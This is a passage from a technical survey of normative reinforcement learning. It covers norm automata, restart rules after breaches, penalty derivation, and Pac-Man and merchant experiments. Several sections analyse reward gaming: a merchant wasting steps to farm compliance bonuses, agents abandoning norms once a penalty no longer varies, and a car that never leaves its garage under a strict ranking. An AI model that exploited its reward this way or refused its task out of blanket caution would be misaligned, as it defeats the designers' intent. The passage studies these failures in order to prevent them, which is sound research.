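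The 2025 paper also adds a task reward, which the agent maximises only among the policies that are best at satisfying the norm. Even with this strict priority, the norm can have little effect on how much task reward the agent earns. In one example, the agent must visit a certain place infinitely often but earns 1 for each step it spends elsewhere. If it stays away for k steps at a time, it averages k/(k + 2), so by visiting once every 200 steps it comes within 1% of what it could earn without the norm. The construction enforces the norm through random checks. At each step, with a small probability β, the agent enters a phase in which it earns less until it makes an accepting transition. Under the weakened ward rule, an uncommitted robot can cross the ward without penalty until the first check, which comes after 20 steps on average at the paper's default β of 0.05.

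Kazemi and colleagues tested this version on seven problems. On all of them, the agents satisfied the norm with probability 1 and earned close to the best possible task reward. The paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026, still gives no guarantee for norms of the form "never do X".

The restriction to absolute liveness ensures that resetting the automaton never changes whether the run satisfies the formula. Under the original ward rule, a reset after the breach at 22:01 would return the automaton to "kept", and the robot would again earn rewards for staying out of the ward, even though the run had already violated the formula. The reward would no longer match the probability of satisfying the formula, but the robot would have a reason to obey for the rest of the night.

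## Restarting the automaton after each breach, 2022 to 2024

If a reset means that the reward no longer tracks the probability of satisfying the formula, this is a drawback only when the designer's real aim is to satisfy the formula. In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni showed in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a single formula can poorly express what a set of norms requires. In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan gave each norm its own automaton, which restarts after every breach.

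### Two duties in one formula

The difficulty comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. An example is the hospital's rule that a robot in the ward during quiet hours must drive slowly. This duty adds nothing when it is joined to the ward rule in one formula. Neufeld and colleagues prove this for any such pair and then try a looser standard. They call a run weakly compliant if, for every norm it breaks, it fulfils the duty that applies after the breach. Under this standard, the original norm adds nothing to the formula.

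The ward rule adds nothing to weak compliance, because a robot that stays out of the ward during quiet hours also keeps the duty to drive slowly there, which never applies to it. Weak compliance therefore requires only that the robot drive slowly whenever it is in the ward during quiet hours, and a robot that crosses the ward slowly every night satisfies it. Full compliance requires the robot to keep both norms, so a robot that crosses the ward during quiet hours fails whether it drives slowly or fast.

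Logicians know the problem from the "gentle murder" example, in which an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. The second duty is superfluous under full compliance, because the agent never kills, but weak compliance permits any number of murders as long as each one is gentle.

Neufeld and colleagues illustrated both failures with a computer game about a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. Bandits attack in certain dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails. Two "pacifist" norms require the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, to negotiate by handing over its goods.

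The only way out of the merchant's home leads through a dangerous area, so under the formula for full compliance the merchant can never leave. Under the formula for weak compliance, its most profitable path goes through that area and a second one that it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues picked these paths by hand because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under development. They got the intended behaviour, in which the merchant commits only the unavoidable breach, from a different program that uses a theorem prover to check which actions comply before each action. That program slows the agent down and cannot plan ahead to avoid situations in which every action is a breach.

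The same paper also proves that no LTL formula can express an obligation itself. Suppose a formula O meant "p is obligatory" and were true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would then mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so every run would satisfy the negation. A compliant run would then satisfy both O and its negation, which is impossible.

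### A penalty and a return to a live state

The normative restraining bolt, a 2024 method by Neufeld and colleagues, consists of the labelling function and a list of violation specifications, each with its own penalty. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as the claim that failing to fulfil it necessarily brings a sanction.

Neufeld and colleagues consider it undesirable to keep punishing an agent that has stopped violating a norm, so they change what happens when the norm's automaton would enter the state "broken". Suppose the automaton for norm i is in state q, and the facts at this step would take it to q′.

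- If q′ is not "broken", the automaton moves to q′ and the agent incurs no penalty.
- If q′ is "broken", the agent incurs the penalty rᵢ. The automaton then returns to its initial state if the norm is a punctual or achievement obligation, and stays in q if it is a maintenance obligation.

Staying in q resembles Kasenberg and Scheutz's suspension of a norm, but it happens automatically. The agent does not have to decide before acting whether to suspend it, so it needs no model of the world and can use ordinary Q-learning.

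At 22:01 the delivery robot enters the ward and incurs the penalty, and the automaton returns to "kept". Another step in the ward would bring another penalty, so the robot has the same reason to leave as it had to stay out. The restart also makes up for the missing training data. The agent never has to act with the automaton in "broken", so what it learned before a breach still applies afterwards.

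For the ward rule, the robot now acts only in the "kept" state. The norm is now just a penalty for each step in the ward during quiet hours, which makes the automaton unnecessary, so ten rules of this kind no longer multiply the number of states by 1,024. Only norms that depend on the past still need an automaton, and for those the choice of restart state also matters.

### Why maintenance obligations restart differently

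Under the isolation rule, a robot must stay out of every ward between visiting the isolation room and being disinfected. The rule's automaton is in the state "bound" during that time and in "free" otherwise. The table shows what happens to one robot under each restart rule.

| Step | Where the robot is | Return to the previous state | Return to the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | isolation room | bound | bound |
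| 2 | corridor | bound | bound |
| 3 | ward | penalty, bound | penalty, free |
| 4 | ward | penalty, bound | free |
| 5 | corridor | bound | free |
| 6 | disinfection station | free | free |
| 7 | ward | free | free |

If the automaton returned to "free" at step 3, the robot could carry germs through the wards for the rest of its shift and receive only one penalty. Returning to "bound" keeps the duty in force until disinfection. Neufeld and colleagues justify this in their 2026 paper on the grounds that an agent can violate a maintenance obligation repeatedly while the obligation remains in force.

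An achievement obligation works the opposite way. An invoice arrives and moves the automaton from "nothing owed" to "owing". The customer has not paid when *overdue* becomes true on day 31, so the automaton would enter "broken". Under the initial-state rule, the customer incurs one penalty for the missed deadline.

Suppose the automaton instead stayed in "owing", and *overdue* remained true until the customer paid. The customer would incur a new penalty every day. This could serve as a late fee, except that payment counts under the formula only before the deadline. A customer who paid on day 32, with *overdue* still true, would incur another penalty, and the automaton would stay in "owing" despite the payment.

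The initial-state rule also has a drawback, because after day 31 it gives the customer no reason to pay late rather than never. This is acceptable for the wedding cake, which nobody wants after the party, but not for the invoice. The designer can add a second norm, for example that the customer must pay within ten days of missing the deadline. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it remains separate from the first norm because it has its own automaton and penalty.

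For the ward rule, the initial state and the previous state are the same, so both restart rules give the same result.

Software for monitoring business processes had offered a similar choice since 2011. In *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, Maggi, Montali and colleagues implemented three strategies to keep a monitor's reports useful after a company or customer had broken a rule. The monitor can ignore the broken rule from then on, reset the rule's automaton to its initial state, or skip the offending event and leave the automaton in the state it was in before. Ignoring the rule corresponds to leaving its automaton in the sink, and the other two strategies match the two restart rules.

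In their example, an investor who receives money must invest it in stocks or bonds before receiving any more. The events are *money*, *money*, *low risk*, *money*, *bonds*. The second *money* breaks the rule under either strategy. After a reset, the monitor no longer records that the investor holds uninvested money, so it accepts the third *money* and reports one violation in all. After a skip, the monitor still requires an investment, so the third *money* is a second violation.

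The difference can be larger. Another rule forbids the same investor from both buying bonds and receiving a high yield. If the investor buys bonds once and later receives a high yield three times, skipping gives three violations and resetting gives one, because the reset erases the record of the purchase.

Maggi and colleagues conclude that there is "no best strategy" and that the choice depends on the application. Neufeld and colleagues go further and tie the choice to the kind of obligation. A wrong choice also matters more in their work because it affects the reward and so changes what the agent learns to do, whereas in a monitor it gives a misleading count of violations.

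### The merchant at the second dangerous area

The main test of the 2024 method reuses the merchant and the two pacifist norms. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and fight in the dangerous areas. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for being under attack there without unloading its goods. They chose these numbers by trial and error and trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes.

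The merchant had to pass through the first dangerous area, because Neufeld and colleagues configured the game to keep it moving towards the market. It gave up its goods in that area, as the contrary-to-duty obligation requires. Later it could choose between a safe route and one with more resources that crossed a second dangerous area, and it took the safe route. It kept both norms as far as the map allowed, which it had not done under either of the single formulas from 2022.

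Neufeld and colleagues argue that without the restarts the merchant would not have avoided the second area, since "it would be punished either way after the first violation". They report no run without the restarts to test this.

The argument is partly right. After the first area, the automaton for the danger rule would be in its sink, and the merchant would incur 5 at every step whether it avoided the second area or entered it. The danger rule would then give it no direct reason to stay out. Whether the merchant would go in also depends on the second norm and the length of each route. It unloaded its goods in the first area, so the automaton for the second norm would not be in its sink. In the second area the merchant would have to give up its goods again or incur 120 for fighting. A penalty of 5 on every remaining step would also favour the shorter route, which might have been the safe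 one.

A later result gives the claim some indirect support. In 2025 Neufeld and colleagues computed the smallest sufficient penalties for the same two norms and got 2.9 for the danger rule. This suggests that the merchant would gain something by entering the second area if the rule had no effect there. A run without restarts would have been easy and would have settled the question.

The experiment is also limited to one learned path on one map, in a game without chance, and the map forces the first breach. Nobody tested a merchant that breaks a norm by accident and then has to decide what to do. Given how the automaton is constructed, the restart should help such a merchant in the same way, because its state after the penalty is one it already knows from training, but the experiment did not measure this.

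The restarts matter even in another case study, where the merchant breaks no norm. An "environmentally friendly" merchant must not take wood from trees unless it has no wood yet. Neufeld and colleagues represent the exception by a reward of 100 that cancels the penalty of 100. When the merchant cuts its first tree, the ban and the exception both apply, and the total is zero.

Without restarts, both automata would now be in their sink states. The merchant would receive −100 and +100 at every later step, again a total of zero. A permitted act would thus have switched off the ban, and the merchant could cut down every other tree without further effect on its reward. With restarts, cutting down a second tree triggers the ban but not the exception, because the merchant already has wood, so it receives −100. The trained merchant took wood exactly once.

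A third case study tests an achievement obligation. The merchant must reach the market before sunset or receive a penalty of 50, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. Each run has only one sunset, so this case shows that the penalty works but does not test the restart.

### Lingering for a bonus

In Neufeld and colleagues' example against compliance bonuses, the merchant starts among bandits, can collect some ore and some forbidden wood for 50 each, and sells each item at the market for 100. As calculated earlier, obeying is the best of the three policies they compare when the bonus r is between about 22 and 60.

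The comparison leaves out a fourth policy. The merchant could let a few escape attempts fail, collecting the bonus each time, then fight its way out and obey the norm for the rest of the journey.

Let V be the value of obeying at once. Waiting one step first is worth r + γV, which is more than V whenever r > (1 − γ)V. With γ = 0.9, V is 75.4 + 6.51r, so waiting is better when r exceeds about 21.6. But r must exceed about 22.0 to keep the merchant from taking the wood. No value of r prevents both the waiting and the taking, so tuning the bonus does not work.

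Neufeld and colleagues' conclusion that no bonus works therefore holds for their example, but narrowly and for a different reason from the one they give. It holds only because the merchant is free to fight after failed escapes and is not penalized for those failures until the fifteenth, which brings a penalty of 50.

The table compares a bonus of 30 for each compliant step with a penalty of 110 for each breach.

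| Policy | Task reward only | With the bonus | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and go straight to the market | 75.4 | 270.8 | 75.4 |
| Take the wood as well | 143.0 | 246.2 | 70.9 |
| Fail to escape 15 times | −10.3 | 227.9 | −10.3 |
| Fail 5 times, then obey | 44.5 | 282.7 | 44.5 |

With the bonus, the best of these policies is to waste five steps among the bandits. With the penalty, the merchant goes straight to the market, because waiting only delays the income from it. Any penalty above 103.1 is enough. Neufeld and colleagues calculated this figure for the bonus, and it is correct for a penalty that the agent incurs once per breach. The penalty has no upper limit in this example, because a merchant that obeys never incurs it.

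Penalties can cause a different kind of delay when every way forward involves a breach. If the ban on dangerous areas is the merchant's only norm and nothing forces it towards the market, it circles near its home until the episode runs out of time, as Neufeld and colleagues describe in the 2025 paper. The merchant complies perfectly, with the same outcome as under the full-compliance formula of 2022. A designer who wants it to break the rule once and get its goods to market instead has to lower the penalty, add a weightier norm that requires the journey, or change the game itself, as in 2024.

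### What a restart forgets

Returning to the previous state discards everything that happened at the step of the breach, including facts that had nothing to do with it. Suppose the hospital's isolation room is inside a ward. The robot enters it while the automaton is in "free", so *isolation* and *ward* become true at the same step. This violates the maintenance obligation, because the duty to stay out of wards begins at that step. The robot incurs a penalty, and the automaton returns to "free". The robot can then go from the isolation room into every other ward without another penalty.

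The opposite error occurs if the disinfection station is inside a ward. The robot arrives with the automaton in "bound" and incurs a penalty for being in a ward, and the automaton stays in "bound". Because the automaton never registers the disinfection, the robot keeps incurring penalties in wards even though it is clean.

To repair both cases, the program can apply the penalty, remove *ward* from the list of facts, and let the automaton read the rest. *Isolation* alone moves the automaton from "free" to "bound", and *disinfected* alone moves it from "bound" to "free". Lahijanian and colleagues' planner uses the same kind of substitution when it treats a carpet as bare floor and applies a penalty.

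Achievement obligations have a harder problem when two duties overlap. Suppose the robot must answer each patient's alarm within three steps, and one answer settles all the alarms so far. The violation specification is

◇(alarm ∧ ¬answer ∧ ○(¬answer ∧ ○(¬answer ∧ ○¬answer))),

which means that at some point there is an alarm and the robot answers neither at that step nor at any of the next three. The automaton counts down the steps left for the oldest unanswered alarm. Now two alarms go off, at steps 0 and 2, and the robot answers neither.

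| Step | Event | One automaton with a restart | One automaton per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first alarm | 3 steps left | first: 3 left |
| 1 | none | 2 steps left | first: 2 left |
| 2 | second alarm | 1 step left | first: 1 left; second: 3 left |
| 3 | none | penalty, then idle | first: penalty; second: 2 left |
| 4 | none | idle | second: 1 left |
| 5 | none | idle | second: penalty |

At step 3 the single automaton penalizes the robot for missing the first alarm and returns to its initial state, "idle". The second patient, whose alarm went off shortly before the first deadline, is still waiting. The robot could answer in time at step 4 or 5, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This is the same incentive collapse, limited to duties already pending at the time of the breach.

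A different restart state would not solve this. The original automaton only has to detect the first breach, and time always runs out on the oldest alarm first, so the automaton never records when any later alarm went off. After step 2 it is in the state "1 step left" whether or not there was a second alarm. At step 3 it should go to "idle" if there was none and to "2 steps left" if there was one, so no single restart state is correct in both cases.

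The previous-state rule keeps an incentive in place. The automaton would stay in "1 step left", and the robot would incur a penalty at every step from step 3 until it answered. But no new deadline would have passed at step 4, and the penalties for a single missed alarm would continue even if no second patient had called.

The repair is to start a separate automaton for each alarm. Each automaton stops when the robot answers its alarm or the deadline passes. The robot then receives one penalty at step 3 and another at step 5. After the first penalty, it still has a reason to hurry to the second patient. Since each automaton can detect only one breach, none needs to restart.

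The extra memory enlarges the state space. The agent's state must now record which of the last three steps brought an alarm that is still unanswered, which gives 8 combinations instead of the single automaton's 4 live states. With a limit of ten steps, there are 1,024 combinations instead of 11. If each duty can remain open indefinitely, as with invoices that have different due dates, the designer also has to limit how many the agent can track at once. Duties that share a deadline, such as sunset, need no separate countdowns, but a single automaton would still impose only one penalty however many duties the agent had failed to fulfil by then.

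## Counting and pricing repeated violations, 2024 to 2026

Restarting the automaton lets a designer penalise every breach separately, but the designer still has to decide what counts as one breach and how large its penalty should be. The first attempt to train agents by counting breaches did not use automata.

### Counting to break a tie

The Normative Supervisor is the theorem-proving program that produced the merchant's intended behaviour in 2022. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced it in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* with a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. Its prover uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule applies unless another rule defeats it. At each step the prover takes the facts of the current state, a possible action and the norms. It finds a violation if it can derive that something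 is obligatory but cannot derive that it is true. The norms can include definitions, for example that unloading one's goods during an attack counts as negotiating.

The supervisor keeps no record of the past, so it has no sink and detects the tenth breach in the same way as the first. For the same reason, it cannot handle the isolation rule or any norm with a deadline.

An earlier training method based on the supervisor penalized the agent by 1 for every step with at least one violation. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, showed how this fails under the merchant's two pacifist norms. Once the merchant is in a dangerous area, it has broken the first norm, so it gets the same penalty whether it negotiates, as the second norm requires, or fights. It therefore chooses to fight, which is more profitable.

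Neufeld's remedy is to count the obligations that each action breaks. Fighting breaks two and unloading breaks one. The agent then chooses its action in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected discounted number of future steps that contain a violation.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest obligations at the present step.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest task value.

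With this rule, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. On another map, avoiding the second area would have forced it through two more, so it entered the second area and broke the ban fewer times overall.

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, so Neufeld also computed the counts in advance for every relevant combination of facts and actions. This computation took 484 milliseconds and reduced the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds.

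The method uses two counts, and the more detailed one only breaks ties. Suppose a robot can either break three norms on a single step or break one norm on each of two successive steps. The first stage counts one bad step for the first option and two for the second, so with γ = 0.9 the robot chooses to break three norms instead of two. The second stage also needs exact ties, but two learned estimates of the same value will rarely be equal in a highly random world, so the program would have to treat nearly equal values as ties.

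### One count for each norm

In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, a method that counts violations of each norm separately. It uses automata and the restart rules from 2024, which are now part of the product MDP's transition function. For each norm, the agent learns a separate action value from a reward of −1 on every step where the norm's automaton would enter "broken" and 0 on every other step. It also learns an action value for its task. To choose an action, it multiplies each norm's value by that norm's penalty and adds the results to the task value.

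A policy is maximally compliant if, in every product state, no other policy has a higher value for any of the norms. The main theorem is that such a policy minimises the expected discounted count of violations of each norm. The proof is short. Let Nₜ be 1 if the agent breaches the norm at step t and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy for this norm is then

E[−N₀ − γN₁ − γ²N₂ − …] = −E[N₀ + γN₁ + γ²N₂ + …].

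The bracket on the right is the discounted count. A policy that maximizes the left side minimizes this count, and a maximally compliant policy does so for every norm at once.

The result holds in every product state, including those just after a breach. From those states, the policy minimises future violations, which the all-or-nothing objective could not ensure.

Without restarts, the algebra would still hold, but the sum would no longer count violations. If the first breach comes at step T and the automaton then stays in "broken", Nₜ is 1 at every step from T onwards, and the sum is γᵀ/(1 − γ). The agent minimises this sum by delaying the first breach, and nothing it does afterwards changes the total. With γ = 0.9 and a first breach at step 0, the total is 10 whether the agent spends one step in the ward or ten. With restarts, the totals are 1 and about 6.5.

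A maximally compliant policy does not always exist. Neufeld and colleagues prove that it does if, in every product state, at least one action is optimal for all the norms together. They describe this as the absence of dilemmas, in which obeying one norm requires violating another. The condition can hold even when perfect compliance is impossible, as when a merchant must pass through one dangerous area but can negotiate there and avoid the next.

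When actions have random outcomes, however, the condition can fail even without a dilemma of this kind. Suppose one corridor carries a 1% risk of ending up in the ward and a 2% risk of blocking a patient, and these risks are reversed in another corridor. The robot might keep both norms in either corridor, but the first is better for the ward rule and the second for the patient rule, so no action is optimal for both.

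For such cases the designer ranks the norms. The agent first considers only the policies with the lowest count for the top norm, then chooses among those by the second norm, and so on, with the task last. A policy that is best in this sense always exists.

Separate values also let a designer switch a norm off after training by setting its penalty to zero. In one test, the merchant was banned from taking wood, but an exception for its first piece took effect after 15 steps. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. However, the learned values describe the policy that the agent followed in training. After the change, the agent picks the best next action as if it will then return to that policy, which may not be the best policy under the new norms.

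### Deriving the penalties

In 2024 the group found the merchant's penalties by trial and error. The 2025 method computes the smallest penalties that enforce a given ranking.

To illustrate this with the delivery robot, we describe each policy by its discounted count of ward violations and its task return. The two routes are the same as before, and the shorter one is inside the ward only at its second step.

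| Policy | Discounted violations | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Around the ward | 0 | 5.9 |
| Stay at the pharmacy | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of p, the route through the ward is worth 8.1 − 0.9p, and the route around it is better if p exceeds about 2.44. Staying at the pharmacy is not best for any p. The policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties form the convex hull.

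With more than one norm, the penalties depend on one another. Suppose urgent medicine must arrive within four steps. If the robot goes round, it breaks this second norm at the fifth step, which adds a discounted count of about 0.66. If the ward rule ranks higher than the delivery deadline, its penalty must now exceed 2.44 plus 0.73 times the penalty for late delivery.

Real problems have too many policies to list in a table. Convex hull value iteration finds the relevant ones the way ordinary value iteration finds the best one, except that it stores a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. To update a state, the algorithm takes each action, combines the vectors of the possible next states weighted by their probabilities, multiplies the results by γ and adds the immediate rewards. It then merges the sets for all the actions and discards every vector that is not best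 under any choice of penalties. It repeats these updates until the sets converge.

The program then picks the vector that satisfies the ranking. A linear program finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which this vector scores higher than every other vector in the hull. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that this guarantee holds only if the agent learns optimal behaviour.

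In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The program set a penalty of 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The merchant went through the first dangerous area to reach the market and avoided the second. The more important norm has the smaller penalty because a merchant who stays away from the market also loses the income from its goods. The penalties show how much extra pressure each norm needs in this game, so a designer cannot infer the norms' ranking from the size of their penalties.

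The computation takes a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign an action to every product state. With 4 actions and 100 product states, that is 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies. For the two norms in this test, the computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) report that it needed up to 256 GB of memory.

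To save time, the linear program may include only the states in which a run can start. This is enough for every state that the intended policy can reach, including through accidents in the model, but not for other states. Suppose someone pushes the delivery robot to the ward door. Crossing the ward from there delivers the medicine on the second step and is worth 9, while going back and round takes seven steps and is worth 5.3. The penalty would have to exceed 3.7 to keep the robot out, but the penalty calculated for the pharmacy was 2.44, so the robot crosses the ward. In the merchant's game, which has no chance events, every unplanned breach leads to a state that this shortcut leaves out. Including all the states in the linear program would fix this, but solving it would take longer.

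### What counts as one violation

The automaton and its restart rule determine what counts as one violation. Under the ward rule, every step in the ward during quiet hours is a violation, so a ten-step visit counts as ten. If engineers make the robot's controller choose an action ten times a minute instead of once, the same visit counts as a hundred, and they would have to reduce the penalty per violation to match.

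Someone at the hospital might say that the robot broke the rule once and then stayed. A violation specification can count entries instead of steps:

◇(quiet ∧ ¬ward ∧ ○(quiet ∧ ward)).

The formula is true if the robot is outside the ward at one step during quiet hours and inside it at the next. The count no longer depends on the length of a step. But once the robot is inside, it incurs no further penalty by staying until morning, so the incentive collapse returns for the rest of the visit. If the robot leaves, it might be penalized again for coming back. The formula also misses a robot that was already in the ward when quiet hours began at 22:00.

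Counting steps is therefore better if the aim is to make the robot leave. A designer who thinks entering is bad in itself, for instance because the doors wake people, can use both specifications, with one penalty for each entry and a smaller one for each step.

The unit being counted can change in ways the designer did not intend. The merchant breaks its market norm if it is at home and the sun sets before it has reached the market. If it is on its home square after sunset, both conditions are true at once, so the automaton detects a violation, restarts, and detects another at the next step. A merchant that waits for sunset one square from home incurs only one penalty for missing the same market.

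The number of violations can also depend on how the norms are divided. The Normative Supervisor counts broken obligations. If one rule forbids entering the north ward and another forbids entering the south ward, an agent that breaks both at the same step can get a different total than it would under a single rule against entering any ward. Under the 2025 method, splitting a norm in two also means setting a second penalty. Counts are comparable between agents only if the agents have the same list of norms and the same time step.

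### Late breaches and a car that never leaves

The theorem concerns a discounted count, so breaches far in the future count for little, as they did for Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner. With γ = 0.9, ten breaches 22 steps from now add up to less than one breach today, so an agent that minimises the discounted count would choose the ten later breaches over the one today.

Discounting affects the merchant who entered the second dangerous area to avoid two others. Suppose both of the later areas were seven steps further on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they would together count as 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, which is less than the 1 for entering the second area. The merchant would then stay out of the second area and break the norm twice later. Whether it accepts one violation now to avoid two later therefore depends on the discount factor and the distances on the map.

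A strict ranking can instead stop the agent from doing its task at all. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car stays in the garage because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying put carries none. This happens however small the risk is and however much the trip matters, because the agent considers its task only when choosing among policies that tie on every norm.

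If a trip is worth 10 and the risk of a collision is one in a million, the penalty for a collision has to exceed 10 million for the car to do better by staying at home. The linear program would return such a penalty without warning of a problem.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore replace the strict ranking with a score for whole policies:

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ highest possible number).

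Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b is a number the designer chooses. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking. With a moderate b, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10. In one version of their Pac-Man game, the player must eat a ghost before a deadline (rank 2) and must not eat the orange ghost (rank 1). It could eat the orange ghost at most twice, so eating it once per game lowers the score by 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Missing the deadline in every game lowers the score by 100. Eating one orange ghost per game therefore lowers the score as much as missing the deadline in 5% of games. With b = 100, the figure would be 0.5%. When they tried larger values of b on this version, the selected policies missed the deadline only slightly less often but ate many more orange ghosts.

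The score also uses the undiscounted number of violations in a game. Training still uses discounting, but the score can be used to reject a policy that only postpones its violations.

*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) relaxes the norms in another way. Tulcan points out that a list of norms may not cover every circumstance in which a violation would be justified. His extension treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it. The designer then has to specify the values as well as the norms.

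### Pac-Man and the second ghost

The 2026 study by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler is the largest test of counted penalties so far. Its maze has 55 food pellets, two ghosts that wander at random and two power pellets. The player earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point per step. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends and the player loses 500 points. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat ghosts for a short time and earn 200 points for each one.

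The norms are:

- *vegan*: do not eat ghosts.
- *permBlue*: eating the blue ghost is permitted, as an exception.
- *hungry*: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- *penalty*: after eating a ghost, stop for one turn.

Neufeld and colleagues combined these into six norm bases and trained agents with two standard neural-network methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates action values, as in Q-learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly and limits how far each update can change them.

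The game was too large for convex hull value iteration, so they searched for the penalties. For each norm base they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000, using a search program that proposed new penalties based on earlier results. In each trial they trained five policies, tested each on 1,000 games and computed the score ζ. On the merchant's map, this kind of search found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy. The search needs little memory but a lot of time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search at that length takes about 2,500 hours of computing.

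They then trained 20 new policies with the best penalties and tested each on 10,000 games. The table shows the averages for agents that received game features, not images, as input.

| Norms | Method | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with *hungry* violated | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 | 64.7% | 84.2% |
| none | PPO | 3.64 | 72.7% | 85.2% |
| *vegan* | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93.1% |
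| *vegan* | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89.2% |
| *vegan*, *hungry* | DQN | 0.09 | 40.6% | 18.1% |
| *vegan*, *hungry* | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 81.7% |
| *vegan*, *hungry*, *penalty* | DQN | 0.86 | 11.9% | 77.4% |
| *vegan*, *hungry*, *penalty* | PPO | 1.10 | 3.3% | 90.0% |

The ban alone reduces the number of ghosts eaten from about 3.7 per game to under 0.01. The DQN agent's average score falls by 621 points, from 1,490 to 869. It loses about 740 points by not eating ghosts but regains some of them by winning more games. Two earlier methods that plan with an abstract model of the game averaged 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game under the same ban.

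These figures are strong evidence that the penalties deter a first breach, but they give little information about what happens after one. An average of 0.0089 ghosts per game means 89 ghosts in 10,000 games. The agent might have eaten one ghost in each of 89 games, or four in each of 22 games. The average would be almost the same, but in the second case the agent would have abandoned the norm completely after the first breach.

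The combination of *vegan* and *hungry* is more informative because it gives the closest available measure of compliance after a breach. The higher-ranked *hungry* norm requires the agent to eat one ghost, which breaks the *vegan* ban, but the ban still applies afterwards. The PPO agent ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games. Without norms, it ate an average of 3.64 per game. So in most games it broke the ban once and then kept it, even though another ghost would have earned 200 points.

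The agent may have eaten some of the extra ghosts by accident. To eat the first ghost, it must take a power pellet, which for a short time also makes it eat the other ghost if they collide. An agent with only the ban can reduce this risk by avoiding power pellets where the maze allows it, so the 5.6% is not directly comparable with the rate for the ban alone.

Compliance with the *penalty* norm also shows a little about how the agent behaves after a breach, although this is not the norm it has broken. The PPO agent with all three norms failed to stop about 3 times for every 1,000 ghosts it ate.

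The DQN agent shows how a low violation count can be misleading. With *vegan* and *hungry*, it ate only 0.09 ghosts per game and violated *hungry* in 40.6% of games, so in at least half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. In those games its score must never have reached 100, which means it complied only because the deadline never came. It won only 18% of its games with these two norms but 77% when the third was added, which suggests that the training had gone badly rather than that the two norms were too hard to combine.

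Neufeld and colleagues have not isolated the effect of the restarts, because they report no run without them, either here or in the 2025 paper. In such a run, the automaton for *vegan* would stay in "broken" after the first ghost, and the agent would incur the same penalty at every step whether or not it ate another. Each further ghost would still earn it 200 points. By the argument about constant rewards, the agent should then eat nearly as many ghosts as it does without norms, unless the recurring penalty makes it end the game early. Comparing the result of such a run with the 5.6% would measure how much the restarts contribute.

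Even that comparison would cover only a simple case. Like the ward rule, *vegan* depends only on the present step, so with restarts it needs no automaton. The agent also breaks the norm on purpose in nearly every training game, so it gets plenty of practice at acting after a violation. None of the norms is a maintenance obligation like the isolation rule, and the choice of restart state matters most for obligations of that kind.

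Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. With *vegan* alone, these agents ate about one ghost in 1,000 games. With *vegan* and *hungry* together, training failed. The agent incurs the penalty for missing the deadline long after it passes up a ghost, and it has trouble connecting the two. The agents saw only pixels of the maze, but the program gave them the exact state of each automaton. If a system had to recognise the relevant facts from images, its mistakes would cause missed or undeserved penalties.

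Agents built on language models would face the same difficulty with facts such as whether a message reveals a patient's diagnosis. Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which such an agent learns from a norm automaton's rewards and must then act after a breach. The closest work uses language models to write the specification. For example, *RM-VLM* (2026) turns plain-language task descriptions into reward machines, which could then be used to train a different agent.
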